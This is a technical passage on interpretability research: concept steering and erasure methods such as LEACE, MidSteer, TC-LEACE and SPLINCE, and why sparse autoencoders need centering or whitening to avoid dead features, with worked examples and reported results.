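A researcher can also steer by removing or reversing the component of an activation along a concept direction. Gaintseva and colleagues proved that setting this component to zero is equivalent to LEACE when the data have zero mean and identity covariance and the concept direction is the difference of class means. The zero mean makes LEACE's constant zero, and the identity covariance means that whitening changes nothing, so LEACE removes only the component along that difference.

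Those conditions are sufficient but stricter than necessary. By the two-class formula for LEACE, this projection and LEACE agree whenever the least-squares probe direction is parallel to δ and the shared mean has no component along δ, however large the mean is in other directions. In the original example, the probe direction is parallel to δ, but the shared mean has a component along δ because the mean of the second coordinate is 3.

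Their own method, MidSteer, replaces one concept with another, such as horses with motorcycles. Let Z₁ be 1 for inputs with the source concept and 0 otherwise, and let Z₂ do the same for the target. Among affine maps f that satisfy

Cov(f(X), Z₁) = Cov(X, Z₂),

MidSteer uses the one with the smallest average squared change. For one pair of concepts, write c₁ and c₂ for the covariances of X with Z₁ and Z₂. If Σ has an inverse, their solution simplifies to

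f(x) = x + [c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹c₁)] (c₂ − c₁).

The fraction measures how much of the source concept is present, relative to the shared mean, and the edit replaces that amount with the target concept. Setting c₂ = 0 gives LEACE, and setting c₂ = −c₁ gives LEACE-Switch, the reversal method in the earlier comparison on images.

Suppose the shared mean is (10, 3), the overall covariance is the identity, and the two concepts are equally frequent. Horses average (11, 3) and motorcycles average (10, 4). The map is then x + (x₁ − 10)(−1, 1). It sends the horse mean to (10, 4) and leaves the motorcycle mean unchanged. If it didn't subtract 10, it would send both means far away, to (0, 14).

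The constraint moves the source mean exactly to the target mean only if the two concepts are equally common in the data, because a covariance with a label also depends on how common the label is. If motorcycles were half as common as horses, the constraint would move the horse mean only halfway from μ to the motorcycle mean.

The edit adds no computation when the model runs, because a developer can fold it into the linear layer that produces the activation. The edit's matrix changes the layer's weights, and its constant changes the layer's bias, or becomes the bias if the layer has none.

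In the earlier test on SDXL, all three methods turned horses into motorcycles about equally well, but they differed on prompts that already asked for a motorcycle. On those prompts, a score for how well an image matches the word "motorcycle" was 70.7 both with no edit and with MidSteer. It fell to 52.9 with reflection through the origin and 53.3 with LEACE-Switch, because those methods turned motorcycles into horses. LEACE-Switch and MidSteer both include the offset μ − Aμ, where A is the map's matrix, so the constraint, not the offset, explains MidSteer's improvement over LEACE-Switch.

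Gaintseva and colleagues also tried to replace toxicity with helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat, and violence with peace in SDXL. The table gives results at a steering strength of 5. The unrelated-concept score runs from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean that unrelated concepts were better preserved.

| Method | Toxicity | Unrelated concepts | Violence | Peace | Image change (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
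| No edit | 0.371 | 8.46 | 99.6 | 71.8 | 0 |
| Through the origin | 0.380 | 3.11 | 20.8 | 96.5 | 122.2 |
| LEACE-Switch | 0.346 | 8.47 | 28.2 | 54.5 | 121.6 |
| MidSteer | 0.281 | 8.48 | 6.0 | 94.0 | 134.6 |

MidSteer reduced toxicity and violence the most, although reflection through the origin scored slightly higher on peace and changed the images less. Equal strengths are not quite comparable, because a complete switch takes a strength of 1 with MidSteer and 2 with the other methods. But MidSteer at strength 3 lowered toxicity to 0.309, which is less than the toxicity with LEACE-Switch at strength 5.

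## 2026: when sparse autoencoders need centering

Sparse autoencoders with identical settings can work well on one network and mostly fail on another. Simon and colleagues tested several kinds of network and found almost no dead (unused) features on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. In a summary for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they reported that 50 to 95% of features were dead in many biology and vision networks.

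They trace the problem to the shared mean. A large mean makes many features inactive before training begins, and reviving them may take millions of steps. Subtracting a suitable center beforehand prevented this in almost every network they tested.

### The constant part of a feature's score

Before any bias, a feature with encoder vector w has the score w·x on an activation x. Writing x as μ + (x − μ) splits the score into two parts:

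w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ).

The first part, the shift, is the same on every token. The second part, the signal, varies between tokens and averages to zero. A feature responds to its input only if the signal is sometimes large enough to outweigh the shift.

In the toy case, one dimension is near 1,000 and the others have a standard deviation of 1. Encoder vectors have length 1, so the signal also has a standard deviation of about 1. A feature with a weight of 0.01 on the large dimension has a shift of 10, so it is active on every token. A feature with a weight of −0.01 has a shift of −10, which is ten standard deviations below zero, so it is never active. The biases start at zero, so they do not cancel the shift.

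In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of length 1 has a typical weight of 1/64 on each dimension, so the typical shift is about 16 in either direction. Over 100,000 tokens, a feature's largest signal is about 4.3. About 39% of features have shifts below −4.3 and never activate, and another 39% have shifts above 4.3 and are active on every token. The remaining 22% are active on some tokens and inactive on others.

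The outlier severity γ compares the two parts:

γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖,

where σ is the vector of per-dimension standard deviations. It is 1,000/64, or 15.6, in the toy case, and about 2.0 in the two-dimensional example with classes A and B. Only the length of the mean matters, so ten dimensions with means of 316 give the same γ as one with a mean of 1,000.

### The share of features that start dead

The same reasoning gives a formula for any γ. Each encoder vector starts as a random unit vector in d dimensions. Its dot product with a fixed vector v is approximately Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation ‖v‖/√d. The shift therefore has a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d across features, and a typical feature's signal has a standard deviation of ‖σ‖/√d across tokens.

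Among N independent Gaussian samples, about one exceeds the mean by C standard deviations, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N). For 100,000 samples, C is 4.26. It changes slowly, from 3.72 for 10,000 samples to 4.75 for a million. A feature's score is never positive if its shift is further below zero than the signal can reach:

w·μ < −C‖σ‖/√d.

Dividing both sides by the standard deviation of the shift cancels √d and gives

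share never positive = Φ(−C/γ).

These features are dead in any autoencoder that uses ReLU. TopK sets a higher bar, because a feature must also rank among the k highest of n scores. When γ is large, shifts differ by much more than any signal, so nearly the same k features win on every token. The score to beat is then the value that only a fraction k/n of the shifts exceed, which is t_k‖μ‖/√d with t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n). A feature's best score is about its shift plus C‖σ‖/√d, so

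share never in the top k ≈ Φ(t_k − C/γ).

This share includes the features whose scores are never positive. For k = 64 and n = 8,192, t_k is 2.42, and 100,000 samples give:

| γ | Score never positive | Never in the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 3% |
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |

As γ grows, the first share approaches 50%, because half of all random vectors point away from the mean. The second share approaches 1 − k/n, or 99.2%, which leaves only the 64 features best aligned with the mean.

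The TopK estimate of 3% for γ = 1 is too low because signals are then as large as shifts, so they also raise the score a feature must exceed. Replacing ‖μ‖ in that score with the typical length of an activation, √(‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖²), raises the estimate to about 20%. The same correction raises the estimate from 84% to 87% at γ = 3 and barely changes it at γ = 8. In Simon and colleagues' simulations, the TopK formula also became accurate above a γ of about 3.

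Wider dictionaries lose a larger share of their features. With a million features and the same k, t_k is 3.8, and the predicted share lost at γ = 3 rises from 84% to 99%.

### Testing the formulas on 454 layers

Simon and colleagues measured dead features in untrained autoencoders at 454 layers of 19 networks for language, images, proteins and genomes. The rank correlation with γ was 0.82 for features whose scores were never positive and 0.89 for features that never reached the top k. Layers of the same network resemble each other, so this is weaker evidence than 454 independent cases would be.

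A rank correlation also tests only the order of the layers. Comparing the results with the predicted curve is a stricter test, and how well they match depends on whether the signals are Gaussian. When the signals are nearly Gaussian, the formula predicts the share of features whose scores are never positive to within about one percentage point. Some layers of ESM3 and another protein model have heavier tails and fewer dead features than predicted. At layer 29 of ESM3, the largest of 100,000 signals is typically 8.0 standard deviations, compared with 4.3 for a Gaussian, so it can make a score positive despite a much more negative shift.

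They normalize each token before computing γ, because the length of an activation multiplies all its scores equally and does not change which features rank highest. Skipping this step inflates the spread, as it did in GPT-2. In the image model DINOv3-7B, skipping it even made the correlation between γ and dead features negative, at −0.61.

### Why training revives some features slowly

A dead feature outputs zero on every token, so small changes to its weights do not affect the loss, and those weights receive no gradient. The feature can become active again only if other parameters change.

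Features that have positive scores but never reach the top k usually revive quickly. At first, the same few features fill the top k on every token, and training increases their activity until they reproduce the mean. The scores of these few features then fall, which lets other features into the top k. In simulations at γ = 20, most of this recovery took about 200,000 steps, even with the decoder bias frozen.

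A feature whose score is negative on every token can recover only if the decoder bias b_d changes. The encoder computes the score as w·(x − b_d) + b_e. The feature's own w and b_e no longer receive a gradient, but b_d still does, through the reconstruction and the live features. When b_d equals a fraction f of the mean μ, the shift shrinks to (1 − f)w·μ. In the toy case, a feature with a shift of −10 needs b_d to reach 57% of the mean before its score is positive on one token in 100,000. When Simon and colleagues froze b_d, none of these features recovered.

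An encoder that does not subtract b_d, such as Anthropic's April 2024 design, cannot revive these features this way. Folding the subtraction into the encoder bias preserves what an autoencoder can represent, but it removes the shared parameter that could revive them. Anthropic's later method sets each feature's initial firing rate, which avoids the problem by cancelling each shift at the start.

Recovery time depends on how fast b_d learns the mean. In the simulations, b_d reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps for γ up to 5. At γ = 20 it had reached about 90% after 2 million steps, and at γ of 30 or more only 50 to 70%, with 75 to 90% of features still dead.

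One cause is that encoder weights multiply the activation, while the bias does not. If a dimension has a mean of 1,000, changing its weight by 0.001 changes the average score by 1, but the bias has to move by 1,000 to cancel the mean. The gradients for the weights also grow in proportion to the mean. Simon and colleagues therefore tried an optimizer that moves every parameter by the same amount per step. The features still learned the mean within a few thousand steps, but after a million steps the bias had covered only about 60% of a mean of length 10.

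The bias learns the mean even more slowly when the features are trained with it, because once a few features reproduce the mean, little error remains for the bias to correct. At γ = 20, the bias reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps when all other parameters were frozen, but only 87% after a million steps of normal training.

Recovery time therefore depends on the absolute length of the mean as well as on γ. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15, and both started with about 98% of features dead, but the mean has a length of about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and about 500 in ESM3. After the same amount of training, 98% of features were still dead in AlphaFold3, compared with 83% in ESM3. Dividing all activations by a constant would shorten the mean without changing γ, so the scaling that many laboratories use probably helps the bias reach the mean sooner.

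### What the auxiliary loss fixes

Gao and colleagues' auxiliary loss for dead features applies ReLU first, so a feature whose scores are always negative still receives no gradient. Simon and colleagues found that the loss also does not make the bias learn faster.

It helps by preventing more features from dying. As the winning features' scores fall and other features start to win, some features' scores drop below zero on every token, so those features die too. At γ = 20, these new deaths cancelled half of the recovery, and at γ = 30 nearly all of it. In the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share of features that were positive but never in the top k fell by 79 percentage points, while the share with permanently negative scores rose by 76.

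The auxiliary loss keeps many of these features above zero until γ reaches about 20. Above 30, most of the permanently negative features were negative from the start, and the loss helps them less. This limit may depend on the training setup. In one simulation at γ = 40, the loss brought the level of dead features close to that with centering, but only after about 800,000 steps.

### What centering changes

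Initializing b_d at the mean makes every shift zero before training. On ESM3, 83% of features started out dead when b_d began at zero, but almost none did when it began at the mean. On AlphaFold3, the same change cut the share from 98% to less than 5%. Without this initialization, the predicted share was 98% for AlphaFold3, with γ near 15, and 97% for the middle layer of ESM3, with γ near 8. The ESM3 prediction was well above the measured 83%. Heavy tails explain part of that difference, since raising C from 4.26 to 8 lowers the prediction to 92%.

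The advantage of centering lasted through training. At the middle layer of ESM3, about 75% of features were still dead without centering, and about 25% with the auxiliary loss. With centering, the share stayed near zero. Normalizing each token instead reduced the share of dead features to about 20%, but the resulting autoencoder captured fewer biological concepts than one with no preprocessing.

Simon and colleagues counted a concept as captured if at least one feature predicted it with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.7. They used 187 concepts from a protein database:

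| Features in the dictionary | Concepts without centering | Concepts with centering |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The smallest centered dictionary captured more concepts than an uncentered one four times its size. Quadrupling the uncentered dictionary added only 12 concepts, probably because most of the extra features were dead.

Artificial data allow a more direct check, because the true feature directions are known. At γ = 40, the average cosine similarity between a true direction and its closest learned feature was 0.97 with centering and 0.38 without it. Centering also made the result less sensitive to the learning rate.

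Features can still die during training after centering. In a ReLU autoencoder on Stable Diffusion 3.5, a strong sparsity penalty left about 80% of features dead, although none were dead at the start. JumpReLU autoencoders on AlphaFold3 had no dead features after centering, but more than 640 features were active on each input instead of the intended 64.

### When the arithmetic mean makes things worse

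The arithmetic mean is a poor center if a few tokens have extremely long activations. In the earlier example, the four ordinary points lie near (10, 3), an offset of length 10.4 from the origin, but an outlier pulls the mean to (208, 3). Subtracting the mean moves the ordinary points to near (−198, 0) and makes their offset 19 times as long. Subtracting the geometric median, (10.58, 3), reduces the offset to about 0.6.

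In general, let m be the center of the ordinary tokens and a the arithmetic mean. Subtracting a leaves ordinary tokens with the offset m − a, which is longer than m whenever

‖a‖ > 2‖m‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between m and a. If they point the same way, the mean has to be more than twice as long as m to do harm. If the outliers also turn it away from m, a shorter mean is enough.

For 15 of the 19 networks, the two centers nearly agree. In the other four, the arithmetic mean is 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the geometric median. In three of these, it also points in a clearly different direction, with a cosine between 0.29 and 0.72. Taking the geometric median as m, all three meet the condition, since 2 × 0.72 is 1.44. The dead features before training fit this pattern:

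| Network | No centering | Arithmetic mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B, layer 3 | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B, layer 4 | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT, layer 16 | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large, layer 20 | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

ModernBERT is a recent language model for analyzing text instead of generating it. The choice of center matters most in these layers, so the difference is usually smaller in other layers. Trimmed means, which leave out extreme values, and coordinate-by-coordinate medians worked about as well as the geometric median, so the evidence favors robust centers in general rather than the geometric median specifically.

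### When variance lies in too few directions

Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, was the main exception to the success of centering. Centering lowered the share of features that were dead before training from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training. All the remaining dead features had positive scores on some tokens but never reached the top k.

In Evo1, 4 of the 4,096 principal components (uncorrelated directions, ordered by variance) hold 99% of the variance. Suppose one centered coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and the others have 1. When that coordinate is strongly positive, the features with the largest positive weights on it activate, and when it is strongly negative, those with the largest negative weights do. Other features can activate only on the rare tokens where it is near zero. Such a coordinate acts like a mean whose size and sign change from token to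 token, so subtracting a constant cannot remove it.

Whitening, which gives every direction the same variance, removed the remaining dead features before training in all 19 networks. Partial whitening was enough on Evo1. Simon and colleagues replaced each variance λ with λ^(1−α), where α = 0 means centering only and α = 1 means full whitening, and no dead features remained once α reached about 0.6. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation lowered the share of dead features only to 49%, because it doesn't remove the correlations between coordinates.

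They recommend whitening when the effective rank is below about 2% of the number of dimensions. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the variance shares, and it equals r when r directions have equal variance and the rest have none. The threshold is rough. Of the eight networks whose tested layer fell below it, five had 21 to 73% dead features after centering, but the other three had less than 3%.

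Active Subspace Initialization is an alternative that leaves the activations unchanged. Wang, Ge and colleagues proposed it in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) after finding that attention outputs vary in fewer directions than the residual stream. It projects the initial encoder and decoder vectors onto the leading principal components, so that features start in directions where the data vary. Together with an optimizer that updates momentum only for features with nonzero gradients, it reduced dead features from 87% to below 1% in a million-feature autoencoder on the attention outputs of Llama-3.1-8B.

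The method does little for Evo1. Its usual setting keeps 768 components, and one or two of them still dominate the competition. Keeping only one or two reduces the number of dead features, but all the dictionary's features then start on a line or in a plane.

### What whitening costs

Whitening can improve features even where few are dead. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) trained matching autoencoders with and without whitening on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They evaluated them with sparse probing, which measures how accurately single features classify text, and with two disentanglement tests, which remove selected features and check whether this affects only the intended concept.

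| | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Sparse probing accuracy | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removing spurious correlations | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted concept removal | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Whitening improved probing for both kinds of autoencoder but clearly improved disentanglement only for ReLU. The two small changes for TopK could be due to chance. Reconstruction became slightly worse, and Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that whitening may make the autoencoder use features on noisy directions. Whitening also centers the data, and they did not test centering alone, so some of the gains may come from centering rather than from equalizing the variance.

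The coordinates in which the loss is computed also matter. Simon and colleagues point out that whitening makes every direction count equally in the reconstruction error. Sarawatula and Klindt undo the whitening before they compute that error, so directions with high variance keep their original weight. Only the encoder, the decoder and the sparsity rule work in whitened coordinates.

Delisle and Tan tested whitening on language models in which one direction holds most of the variance, such as Qwen-2.5-7B. They subtract the mean first, but this cannot remove a direction along which a few tokens differ greatly from the rest. Their alternative, bypass, removes each activation's component along it before encoding and adds the same component back after decoding. All three versions below use 64 numbers per token:

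| Qwen-2.5-7B | Total variance unexplained | Unexplained outside the main direction | Next-token loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centering only | 0.040% | 32.3% | 2.505 |
| Bypass | 0.025% | 20.2% | 2.465 |
| Whitening | 0.096% | 19.6% | 2.465 |

Whitening more than doubled the total error, but the model predicted text as well as it did with bypass. The total mostly measures error in the main direction, so it can be low even when errors in other directions are large. On GPT-2, whitening helped little outside the main direction and slightly raised the next-token loss, from 4.114 to 4.136.

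Bypass also made the most important features more consistent between training runs. With centering alone, on average 47 of the 50 most important features in GPT-2 had no match in a second run. Across the affected models, bypass raised the share of top features with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

### Why language models can often do without centering

For every language model in their study, Simon and colleagues found settings that left no dead features after training, even without centering. Before training, the share of dead features at one layer of each model was 4% in Pythia-70M, 10% in Pythia-410M, 33% in GPT-2 and 68% in ModernBERT. But when γ is low, few features have permanently negative scores, and the bias learns the mean quickly enough to revive those that do.

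Anthropic's April 2024 results are consistent with this. Fewer than 1% of features were dead at the end of training, even though the encoder lacked the subtraction that can revive features with permanently negative scores. Over the 10 million samples Anthropic used to define a dead feature, C is 5.2. If the Gaussian formula holds, a dead share below 1% implies γ was below about 2.2.

It would be risky to assume that all language models have a low γ. If activations have equal length, the average cosine c between random pairs gives γ directly:

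γ = √(c/(1 − c)).

Holmström and colleagues list a cosine of 0.95 for BLOOM-7.1B, which corresponds to a γ of 4.4. They list 0.99 for Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B, which corresponds to a γ of about 10, higher than in the middle layer of ESM3. The language models in Simon and colleagues' study are mostly small or old, and none is a recent model that generates text. The cosines come from particular layers and datasets, so γ needs to be measured at the layer where the autoencoder will be used.

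Starting b_d at the geometric median avoids much of this uncertainty and takes little extra computation. Simon and colleagues calculate the median from only 500 tokens, and starting there adds no computation when the autoencoder runs.

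## 2026: what equal class means leave readable

A concept eraser such as LEACE makes the class means equal, but the activations still vary around them, and this variation can reveal the class.

The guarantee in *LEACE* covers only linear scores with an intercept, evaluated by expected convex loss on the distribution used to fit the eraser. It does not cover nonlinear predictors, subgroups or new data. After erasure, a linear score has the same average in each class, but its median and spread can still differ between classes.

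### Thresholds and rankings

Suppose an eraser has given both classes in the two-dimensional example a mean of 3 in the second coordinate. The noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in class A and 1 in class B. No linear probe can beat a constant guess on log loss. But a rule that assigns everything above 3.68 to B correctly classifies 91% of A and 25% of B, or 58% overall. About 6.7% of B lies above 4.5, compared with only 0.13% of A, so an activation there is about 50 times as likely to come from B. The AUROC is still 0.5, because a random member of B is equally likely to lie above or below a random member of A.

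Skewed classes can change the ranking too. Suppose the coordinate is always 3 in class A, while in class B it is 2 for 90% of activations and 12 for the other 10%. Both classes then have a mean of 3, but a random activation from B ranks below one from A 90% of the time, for an AUROC of 0.9. A threshold at 2.5 classifies 95% of activations correctly.

This rule does not reduce log loss. Tilting a probe toward low values moves the scores of nine in ten B activations one unit in the right direction and the score of the tenth nine units in the wrong direction. These effects cancel for a small tilt, and because log loss is convex, a larger tilt is worse than none.

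*Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a logistic regression fitted to the same data therefore outputs a constant and has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. This common check always passes on the fitting data, so it provides no evidence about other linear scores.

If classes A and B have equal means, no threshold can separate them perfectly, because the means would differ if all of A lay above the threshold and all of B below it. But accuracy can approach 100% as the outliers in B become rarer and more extreme.

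Many erasers remove the concept only approximately, and a small improvement in log loss over a constant guess can still come with a large improvement in accuracy. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) considers a classifier that always gives the correct one of two equally frequent classes a probability slightly above one half. If that probability is 51%, the log loss is 0.673, compared with 0.693 for a constant guess, but the accuracy is 100%.

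### When one classifier feeds another

A second classifier can recover the concept from the outputs of a classifier trained on erased activations, even if both are linear apart from their final step. Suppose class A has equally common clusters at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class B has clusters at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both class means are at the origin, so no linear predictor beats a constant guess.

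A softmax classifier with four outputs can identify the cluster. If each output's weight vector is three times the position of one cluster, an activation at (1, 1) gets scores of 6, −6, 0 and 0, and the softmax gives the correct cluster a probability of 99.5%. A second linear classifier can then detect A by adding the probabilities of its two clusters. It needs the softmax's nonlinearity, because the scores before the softmax are linear in the activation. If the clusters surrounded (10, 3) instead of the origin, the softmax classifier would also need intercepts, such as −39 for the output with weights (3, 3).

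A first classifier with two possible outputs is safer than one with four. If it gives only a yes-or-no answer, the second classifier can copy, reverse or ignore that answer. Each option is equivalent to a single threshold on a linear score, so the second classifier adds nothing. Ravfogel and colleagues prove this for activations that are guarded against such threshold rules. Equal class means alone do not ensure that protection. In the skewed example, a yes-or-no classifier with its threshold at 2.5 would identify the class with 95% accuracy.

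They tested both cases on biographies after RLACE had erased gender from BERT's activations. Across 15 pairs of professions, classifiers trained to distinguish the two professions leaked little about gender. They then trained softmax classifiers specifically to reveal gender. With four to eight outputs, the predicted labels recovered almost all the gender information. This shows that such classifiers exist, but one trained only to predict professions may leak much less. The result also undermines an earlier argument that a language model's output layer cannot use an erased concept because the layer is linear. That argument overlooks the softmax that follows the layer.

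Nonlinear erasers try to remove more than differences in means. MiMiC matches covariances, and LEOPARD, the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025), matches whole distributions. Keeping fewer dimensions in LEOPARD makes the concept harder to recover but leaves less room for other information. The research company d_model reports that AI agents designed erasers that outperform LEACE against nonlinear probes while making equally small edits.

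Networks can also use these remaining differences. A commenter on d_model's post removed the difference between the means of two structural classes in the protein model ESM-2. Then editing the shapes of the classes lowered the likelihood of the correct amino acid by 2%.

### Equal overall, different within a diagnosis

A hospital might share numerical summaries of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but want to hide whether a patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Doctors use these tubes to treat collapsed lungs, so the two labels are strongly associated. Suppose an eraser has produced the following averages for one coordinate:

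| | Chest tube | No chest tube |
|---|---|---|
| Mean with a collapsed lung | 10 | 16 |
| Mean without one | 0 | 6 |
| Share with a collapsed lung | 80% | 20% |
| Overall mean | 8 | 8 |

The overall means are equal, so the eraser has met its target. But among patients with the same diagnosis, those with a tube average 6 lower. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can use this difference to help predict which patients have a tube.

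The difference arises because the eraser equalizes overall means. A collapsed lung raises the coordinate by 10 in both groups and is 60 percentage points more common among patients with a tube. This alone would make the overall mean for patients with a tube 6 higher, so the eraser has to lower their values by 6 within each diagnosis. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that, in general, if the task and the concept are associated, an edit that keeps a linear task signal cannot equalize the concept groups' means both overall and within every task label. Changing the eraser's constant does not help, because it moves all four groups by the same amount.

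Even when the task and the concept are unrelated, the concept can still shift the representation within each task label. It might raise a coordinate by 1 under one label and lower it by 1 under the other, so the differences cancel overall.

The edit also makes the diagnosis harder to predict. In the table, patients with both a collapsed lung and a tube are only 4 above patients with neither, although the diagnosis alone makes a difference of 10. These are the two most common groups, so the smaller gap affects many comparisons.

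### Chest X-rays and faces

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* tests this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. A collapsed lung appears in 3,196 images, a chest tube in 1,423, and both in 1,253. The main experiment uses RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays, which represents each image as 768 numbers.

The researchers fitted LEACE on one group of patients, trained attackers on a second group and tested them on a third. The attackers were logistic regressions and small neural networks that tried to detect tubes, with or without knowing the diagnosis. TC-LEACE, which the paper introduces, equalizes the means within each diagnosis instead of overall. All results are AUROCs:

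| Prediction | No edit | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, diagnosis unknown | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within a diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within a diagnosis, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the data still reveal information about tubes beyond the diagnosis, since the AUROC within a diagnosis is 0.771. The overall AUROCs don't show this, because an attacker without the diagnosis reaches 0.804, while the diagnosis alone reaches 0.886.

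Most of this leakage is nonlinear, which LEACE's guarantee does not cover. The logistic regression's 0.606 is more relevant to the equal-means guarantee, but it could come partly from fitting LEACE on different patients. To check this, the researchers also fitted the erasers on the data to be released. Logistic regression still reached 0.564 among patients without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among those with one. With TC-LEACE, these figures fell to 0.502 and 0.483, so some of the linear leakage came from choosing the wrong target.

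Another method, the same as oracle LEACE up to a constant, made the leakage worse. Within a diagnosis, a neural network's AUROC rose from 0.877 on the original data to 0.944. Belrose had warned that oracle LEACE can add information about the label in this way.

TC-LEACE has nearly the same formula as LEACE:

r(x) = x − W⁺ Π_C W (x − μ).

The matrix Π_C projects onto the whitened covariances between activations and tubes within each diagnosis. With two diagnoses and a yes-or-no concept, it removes at most two directions. Fitting the map requires diagnosis and tube labels for every example, but applying it requires neither. Like LEACE, it preserves the shared mean.

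The main benefit of TC-LEACE here was a better linear diagnosis. Leakage within each diagnosis was about the same, but tubes were easier to detect without the diagnosis (0.857 compared with 0.804). Whether this matters depends on whether recipients are already allowed to infer tubes from the diagnosis.

The paper repeats the comparison on celebrity photographs, using 85 pairs of attributes and four image models. After LEACE, the average AUROC within task labels was still 0.860 to 0.900, again mostly because of neural networks. For CLIP, one of the models, logistic regression reached 0.579. TC-LEACE reduced the loss of task accuracy mainly for strongly associated attributes. Over all pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

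### Keeping the task signal with SPLINCE

SPLINCE also tries to protect a task, but it keeps the class means equal overall. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, look for the matrix P that changes centered activations least while satisfying

PΣ_XZ = 0 and PΣ_XY = Σ_XY,

where Z is the concept and Y the task label. The first condition erases the concept, and the second leaves the covariance with the task unchanged.

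For a two-class concept and a two-class task, their solution simplifies to

r(x) = x − [g·(x − μ) / (g·δ)] δ, with g = Σ⁻¹(δ − tη).

Here δ is the difference of class means for the concept, η is the same difference for the task, and t is the number that makes g·η zero. LEACE has the same form with t = 0. Both methods move activations along δ, but SPLINCE sets the distance with a probe that is unaffected by the task difference.

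Suppose the shared mean is (10, 3), the overall covariance is the identity, the concept direction δ points along (0, 1) and the task direction η points along (1, 1). LEACE sets the second coordinate to 3, which removes half of the squared length of η. SPLINCE sets it to 3 + (x₁ − 10), which keeps all of η but doubles the average squared edit from 1 to 2. If η pointed along (1, 10), SPLINCE would set the second coordinate to 3 + 10(x₁ − 10), and the average squared edit would be 101. SPLINCE's average squared edit grows rapidly as the task and concept directions become more alike.

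The offset also becomes more important. Without it, LEACE would move the mean in this last case from (10, 3) to (10, 0), while SPLINCE would move it to (10, 100). Holstege and colleagues add a constant of the same form as LEACE's, μ − Pμ, which prevents both shifts.

They tested SPLINCE in the last layer of Llama models, on prompts such as "The plumber wanted that". They measured the factor by which a one-unit increase in a profession's stereotype score or factual gender score changed the likelihood of "he" relative to "she", so a value of 1 means no effect. "Waitress", for example, is factually female, while "nurse" is only stereotypically female.

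| Edit | Llama-2-7B: stereotype | Llama-2-7B: fact | Llama-3-8B: stereotype | Llama-3-8B: fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three methods removed most of the stereotype effect, and SPLINCE kept the largest factual effect. Although SPLINCE keeps a covariance fixed, this evidently does not keep the model's behavior fixed. In Llama-2-7B, it raised the factual effect from 15.71 to 24.27, and to 78.17 when applied to the last nine layers.

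SPLINCE has no advantage over LEACE for a newly trained linear classifier without a penalty on its weights. Holstege and colleagues prove that two projections that remove the same directions produce activations related by an invertible linear map, so such a classifier makes the same predictions with either. With a penalty, the predictions can differ. In biographies where gender and being a professor agreed 90% of the time, LEACE kept only 7% of the squared length of the task covariance, and classifiers with a penalty did better after SPLINCE. On the full set of 28 professions, where the association is weaker, retrained classifiers were 81.6% accurate with both methods.

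Results in language models also vary. SPLINCE beat the other erasers in two of three Llama models on a test of which profession a pronoun refers to, but its accuracy fell as the researchers applied it to more layers. They have no theory that predicts when it will beat LEACE. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* adds that SPLINCE cannot prevent leakage within task labels, because it keeps the task signal while equalizing the concept's means overall.

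### New samples and new populations

All these erasers use estimated means, so class means that match exactly on the fitting data will differ slightly on new data. Error in the estimated difference between class means weakens the guarantee, but error in the estimated shared mean doesn't, because it changes only the eraser's constant.

Suppose n examples include a fraction p from one class, and whitening has given every direction a variance of about 1. Each coordinate of the estimated difference then has a sampling variance of about 1/(np(1 − p)). The eraser removes the estimated direction exactly, but the true difference still has small components in the other d − 1 directions. If the original difference is large compared with the sampling error, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* estimates the squared length that remains as

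(d − 1)/(np(1 − p)).

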